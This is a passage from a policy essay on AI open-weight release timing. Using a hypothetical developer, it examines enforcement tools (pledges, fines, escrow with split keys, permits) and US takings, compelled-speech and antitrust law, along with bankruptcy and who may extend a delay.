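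| Government review, June 2026 order | End of the government's access | Up to 30 days | Voluntary; the August framework excludes open models | 1 August 2027, or 31 August if officials include open models |

The dates differ mainly because the rules protect against different things. The review lets the government find out what a model can do, while the cap is meant to avoid giving attackers anything new. Only the rules that delay release until defences are in place take account of whether hospitals are ready.

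The cap and the defences rule would also conflict in Larkfield's case. From December 2027 to June 2028, attackers could use the Chinese model against unprepared hospitals while Larkfield still withheld an equivalent. Keeping Larkfield's weights secret would do little to protect hospitals in those six months, and it could deny some of them a model they might prefer to a Chinese one. A sensible version of the defences rule would therefore let Larkfield publish early, provided the Chinese model was as good at attacking hospital software.

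The exception would apply only if an open model with that skill appeared. This would be least likely for the most dangerous capabilities, because a rule adopted by every country would keep all developers from publishing the first such model. For those capabilities, the length of the delay does depend on the defences.

### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 turned these questions into a public dispute. It prompted a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and lists more than 200 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Reflection. The organisations argue that open models cut costs, free customers from relying on one supplier, and give defenders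 tools comparable to those of attackers. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for spam or poor medical advice, where officials can respond after the first cases. It is a bad rule for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the first case could be the catastrophe. Pre-release tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability before anyone is harmed, and the rigorous evaluation that the signatories support could include such tests.

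The letter doesn't commit its signatories to publishing anything, so a company can oppose compulsory delays and still delay its own releases for as long as it likes. Google and OpenAI signed it while keeping their best models closed. SpaceX also signed, although xAI, which it owns, had apparently missed the date it set for publishing Grok 3.

OpenAI's position is especially unclear. Before it signed, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI said it supported open source within a national framework, but did not explain how the framework would work. In June, under pressure from the administration, it had first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying such a process should not become "the long-term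 default". OpenAI seems willing to accept a temporary review, but it has not proposed a rule for when weights should be released.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He added that a US ban on Chinese models would not help "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), he instead wants controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety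 tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

In June, Amodei had gone further, saying that the government should be able to stop a release that outside testers find unacceptably risky (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*). For Larkfield, this would work much like the defences rule. If the testers judged the weights too dangerous for hospitals in August 2027, the weights would stay closed. Amodei's proposal, as reported, gives no date for a second decision.

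David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which safety rules mainly protect the largest companies. Amodei's proposal isn't a ban, but a single test for all models would be much harder for open ones to pass, because attackers can remove their safeguards. That difference reflects a real risk and would also be worth a lot of money to Anthropic. The best protection against capture is to have a body with no stake in the result set a test that compares each model with the available substitutes.

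Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter company signed the letter, had predicted on 12 July that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully stronger than GLM-5.2. That now looks unlikely, because Moonshot published the stronger K3.1 Pro in November and people could still download it in December. Lambert also argues against such a rule. He says a US ban would stop law-abiding American companies while criminals downloaded the same model from abroad, so only a global agreement could cap open models. He adds that hosted models are less secure than their owners suggest, since outsiders got unauthorised access to Mythos even during its most limited release.

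Lambert and Amodei thus agree that an American ban on Chinese weights would do little to stop attackers. Removing the weights from American websites and cloud services might deter a few amateurs, but anyone determined could find another copy. Lambert's objection is weaker against a rule for American models that are ahead of every open rival, because there is no foreign equivalent to download. Larkfield's model is ahead of every open rival from August to December 2027, and after that Lambert's objection applies almost in full.

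The lobbying continued into December. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance stressed lower costs across many industries. A compulsory publication date has no comparable backer. Closed developers would lose the right to keep their weights private, and companies that already publish would face stronger free competitors. The researchers and small businesses who would use the weights have the most to gain, and Lambert's complaint that open models lack a powerful economic champion applies even more strongly to them.

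## Can a promise to disclose later be enforced?

Suppose Larkfield launches a hosted model on 1 August 2027 and promises to publish the weights a year later. The promise helps Larkfield immediately, because critics soften and some customers sign up expecting to run the model themselves. But it also creates a commitment problem, because by August 2028 Larkfield has already had these benefits and can save money by breaking the promise.

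The revenue figures used earlier show how tempting it would be to delay. If the model earns $1 billion over its lifetime and its revenue halves every six months, Larkfield still makes about $1 million a day from it when the year ends. If publication would halve that, each day of delay is worth about $500,000 to Larkfield, before counting any damage to the next model. Larkfield can delay without refusing outright by announcing one more round of safety tests, and then another. Some of these delays would be honest, which makes the dishonest ones hard to spot.

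A developer that breaks its word loses some trust, but this did not get Grok 3 published on time.

### Pledges, licences and fines

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If Larkfield's sales staff tell hospitals they will be able to run the model themselves from August 2028, some will buy it partly for that reason, and the FTC might have a case. But a missed date doesn't prove deception, since Larkfield may have meant what it said in 2027. The FTC would want evidence that the company never intended to publish, or that it kept repeating the promise after changing its mind. Even if the agency won, the usual result would be an order to stop misleading people, perhaps with refunds, and Larkfield would not have to release the weights.

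Vague pledges are even harder to enforce. OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as "close". Without those definitions, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

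Larkfield could write its promise into customer contracts instead. A hospital could then sue without proving dishonesty. But courts usually award money for a broken contract, and the hospital's loss might be small if it could download a similar model for free. If a court did order Larkfield to deliver the weights, the hospital might get a private copy without the weights being released to the public.

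Some software companies use licences that convert automatically, and these work because people already have the code. Larkfield could grant a licence today that takes effect in August 2028. From then on it would be unable to sue anyone for using the weights, but nobody would have them.

A fine deters late disclosure only if it exceeds what the company gains by delaying. A fine of $10,000 a day, close to what US law allows for unreported drug trials, would take back 2% of the $500,000 Larkfield gains each day. If Larkfield thinks there is one chance in four that anyone will enforce the rule, the fine has to exceed $2 million a day. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Under a similar cap, if a court treated the missed date as one violation, Larkfield would recover the fine in two days. A daily fine set as a share of revenue would work better, provided someone can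 suspend it when testers find a real danger.

### Permits and public contracts

A government could also make publishing the weights a condition of something Larkfield wants, such as being allowed to sell the hosted model after August 2028. A sales ban would remove the revenue that makes waiting attractive. But hospitals that depend on the service would lose it, so officials might hesitate to enforce the ban. The US also has no general licence for launching AI models to which it could attach such a condition.

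Governments could use public contracts to enforce disclosure without creating a new licensing system. An agency that buys access to Larkfield's model could specify a publication date and withhold part of the payment until Larkfield publishes. This binds only companies that want the contract, and officials still have to be willing to use their rights. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets US agencies force the owners of federally funded inventions to license them in some circumstances, but no agency did so in the law's first four decades, despite several requests concerning expensive drugs.

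### Putting the weights in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Business customers have long used escrow for software. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. Larkfield could deposit its weights at launch, with instructions to publish them on 1 August 2028 unless an authorised body extends the delay. Publication would then require no further action from Larkfield.

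A good escrow agent is hard to find. Commercial escrow companies know the legal work, but most of what they store is of little interest to a foreign intelligence service. A government laboratory could guard the weights better, but it might want to use them or prevent their release. A nonprofit evaluator may lack the necessary security, and it depends on developers for access to other models.

One solution is to encrypt the weights and divide control of the key. Cryptographers can split a key into five shares so that it can be recovered from any three, while two reveal nothing about it. Larkfield could hold one share, and the regulator, an evaluator, a university and a court-appointed trustee could each hold one of the others. No single holder could then publish early or block publication.

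The agent also has to check that Larkfield deposited the right model. A cryptographic hash can show that nobody has changed the file since the deposit, but Larkfield could have deposited a weaker model to begin with. The agent should therefore run the deposited model and send the same randomly chosen requests to it and to the hosted service. It should then compare the probabilities that each version gives to possible next words, which is more reliable than comparing the answers themselves because their wording is usually partly random. If the models are the same, the probabilities should be very close, though not identical, because different chips round numbers differently. The agent would also need the software that runs the model, and would have to repeat the check after major updates.

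A second copy gives thieves another target. Suppose Larkfield's copy of the weights has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, and the agent's copy, which is less secure, has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or nearly 12%, so the deposit makes theft about six times as likely. Encryption reduces this risk, but the agent can't test an encrypted model in the ordinary way. It could run the tests on isolated machines inside Larkfield's own data centre, watch the weights being encrypted there, and take away only the encrypted copy.

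Another option is to lock the file with a puzzle that takes a computer a set time to solve, which removes the need for key holders. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle meant to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing, and another team needed only two months with specialised hardware. Such puzzles are therefore an unreliable way to time a release, and they can't be paused if testers discover a danger.

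### Pesticide data and the price of a secret

A US law that forced Larkfield to publish would face a constitutional challenge. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on business secrets is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*.

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the US must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. A 1978 law barred the EPA for ten years from using a company's data on a new active ingredient to assess a rival's product, unless the company agreed. For the next five years, a rival could rely on the data if it offered to pay, and arbitrators would set the price if the companies disagreed. After that, rivals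 could rely on the data without paying.

The law had separate rules for publication. The EPA could disclose most health and safety data at any time, even if this revealed trade secrets. It could disclose manufacturing processes only when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Monsanto argued that both the use and the disclosure of its data were takings.

The justices agreed that a trade secret can be property and that disclosure destroys that property, because the secret's value lies in keeping it from competitors. But whether the government had to pay Monsanto depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data.

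| Data submitted | What the law promised at the time | Was disclosure or use by the EPA a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise without adequate payment |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use, with public access to most safety data | No |

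Ballotpedia's *Ruckelshaus, Administrator, United States Environmental Protection Agency v. Monsanto Co* records a vote of 7 to 1, though Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on the oldest data. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could not stop the disclosure and could only claim money from the government afterwards.

The safest law for AI would therefore set its terms in advance. If Congress announced that any frontier model launched from 2028 would have one year of exclusivity before compulsory publication, Larkfield would know this before it launched. If Congress promised two years and later cut the period to one, Larkfield would have a strong claim for compensation, since publishing a year early would cost it about $94 million on the revenue figures above. Its claim for models launched before the law passed would fall between these two cases, because nobody promised Larkfield that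 their weights could stay secret, but it also never gave them to the government in exchange for anything.

Advance notice may still not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that could justify taking part of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of a dangerous product. Larkfield's test results closely resemble that kind of information, but its weights are the product itself. In 2002 a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists.

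More recent rulings in the western states favour disclosure. Oregon requires drug companies to report pricing information, and may publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. A district court ruled that publishing them was a taking, according to the property law blog Inverse Condemnation. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The drug industry's association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court in February to take the case, arguing that the ruling leaves drug makers unable to bring takings claims at all.

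xAI made a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It called the requirement a "per se" taking, one that demands payment regardless of the company's expectations, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had described AI companies' secrets in general and had not identified its own, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. Larkfield wouldn't have this difficulty, because its weights are one specific file that it has plainly kept secret.

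### Is compulsory publication compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak about how it builds Grok. It wants courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to have a compelling reason for the law and to show that it goes no further than necessary. In the Oregon case, Judge Carlos Bea would have applied that test to the requirement that drug companies explain their pricing strategies.

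California replies that a factual statement that helps customers choose between products is "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts allow governments much more control over commercial speech than over other speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a lenient test for laws that make accurate product information public, because developers otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems. In March, the judge mostly accepted California's view but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

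The reply works well for test scores, which customers can use to compare models. It may work less well for a company's opinion of its own risks. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A duty to publish the results of a hacking test resembles the reports the court allowed, while a duty to estimate the chance of a catastrophe resembles those it blocked.

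For weights, the commercial speech argument is weak, since a customer learns almost nothing from two terabytes of numbers. A government would do better to argue that weights are a working product and that handing them over isn't speech. But stressing the product's value would make publication look more like a taking. Larkfield would probably make both claims, because a court that accepted the speech claim could stop publication, while a takings claim would usually bring only compensation.

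### Agreements to wait together

Larkfield might be more willing to delay, or to keep its promises, if its competitors were bound by the same terms. But a joint delay could break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit what they supply. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause in AI development could fall into this category. A joint delay in releasing weights has the additional problem of keeping free models off the market while the same companies sell hosted ones.

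Good intentions may not protect a laboratory from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger public safety. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) quotes the Court's holding that a defence can't rest on the assumption "that competition itself is unreasonable". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a laboratory would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out, and state governments could sue even if federal officials had no objection.

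Felstead assesses four pause designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. The table adapts them to the release of weights.

| Design | What it would mean for weights | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Larkfield waits a year whatever its competitors do | Low |
| Joint agreement | The laboratories promise each other that none will publish for a year | High |
| Shared auditor | Each laboratory signs with the same auditor, and a dangerous finding about one model delays the others too | Lower, but still serious |
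| Legal requirement | A law sets the delay for everyone | None for obeying it |

The monitoring and penalties that would enforce a joint delay would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. An agreement that sets a latest publication date but leaves the laboratories free to publish earlier seems much safer, since it would increase the supply of open models. Federal agencies have opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and they could reduce the uncertainty by issuing new guidance. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution but thinks one is unlikely in the near term.

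### Foreign developers, bankruptcy and sale

The US can't order Moonshot to publish a model, but it can set conditions for selling hosted access to Americans. AB 2013 takes this approach by applying to systems available to Californians. Such conditions also prevent Larkfield from avoiding disclosure by transferring its model to a foreign subsidiary and still selling it at home. A foreign developer with few American customers would probably leave the market, and even if it had many, its own government might forbid it to deposit weights with an American agent.

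If Larkfield goes bankrupt in March 2028, its creditors will want to sell the weights, and publication would destroy most of their value. The *Monsanto* opinion notes that a trade secret can be placed in a trust, and that it passes to the trustee who manages a bankrupt company's property. Larkfield should therefore, on the first day, give the escrow trust its own right to publish, because a bankruptcy trustee might refuse to honour a promise of permission later. Even this may fail if Larkfield was already insolvent when it made the deposit, since US courts can reverse some transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy.

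| Remedy | If Larkfield goes bankrupt | If Larkfield sells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Creditors have every reason to ignore it | The buyer has promised nothing |
| Customer contract | Customers may have only a claim for money | It binds the buyer only if the buyer takes over the contract |
| Fine | It joins Larkfield's other debts | It may miss the buyer unless the duty follows the model |
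| Permit condition | It has no force once the service closes | It binds a buyer that wants to run the service |
| Escrow trust | The agent can probably still publish | The agent can publish on the original date |

Regulators have occasionally held a bankrupt company to its promise. The online toy shop Toysmart had told customers that it would never share their personal data, but it put its customer list up for sale when it failed in 2000. The FTC sued, and a Disney company eventually paid to have the list destroyed. Toysmart had only promised to keep data private, and it would be harder to make a bankrupt company publish its most valuable asset.

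### Who may extend the delay?

Someone needs the power to stop the escrow agent from publishing if testers discover a serious danger before August 2028. Larkfield shouldn't have it, because it earns about $500,000 from each extra day. A regulator would also be biased toward delay, because people will blame it for an attack that uses the weights but not for research that the delay prevented.

Courts are more independent. In October 2026 Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). Few judges can assess a hacking test themselves, but judges can appoint experts and have to give reasons for their decisions. A sensible division would let the regulator suspend publication for 30 days by itself and require a judge's approval for anything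 longer. Similarly, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days.

The regulator should have to show that the deposited weights, after hostile fine-tuning, would give attackers substantially more help than the open models they can already download. It should also have to name the defence that needs more time and say when that defence will be ready. Lost sales and embarrassing results shouldn't count as reasons for delay.

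Limits on renewals are harder to set. Suppose a judge reviews each extension every 90 days and wrongly renews a groundless one 30% of the time. If the reviews are independent, the chance that a groundless extension survives four reviews is less than 1%. But suppose the model is dangerous, and the judge correctly renews the delay 95% of the time. The chance that the weights are still secret is 81% after four reviews and 66% after eight. Frequent reviews therefore end unjustified secrecy quickly but eventually lead to the release of many dangerous models.

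A limit of four renewals, or about a year, seems reasonable when a defence is on its way. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, its weights should stay secret until a court finds that the danger has passed. Larkfield should also have to give up what it earns from an extension, for instance by paying the extra revenue into a fund for the hospitals' defences. Otherwise it would have an incentive to help the regulator justify another extension.

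An extension could also face a speech challenge if the government used it to stop Larkfield from publishing. American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance, and they haven't settled whether weights count as speech. Larkfield could avoid much of this dispute by accepting the extension rules in the escrow agreement at launch, before either side knows who will want the delay.
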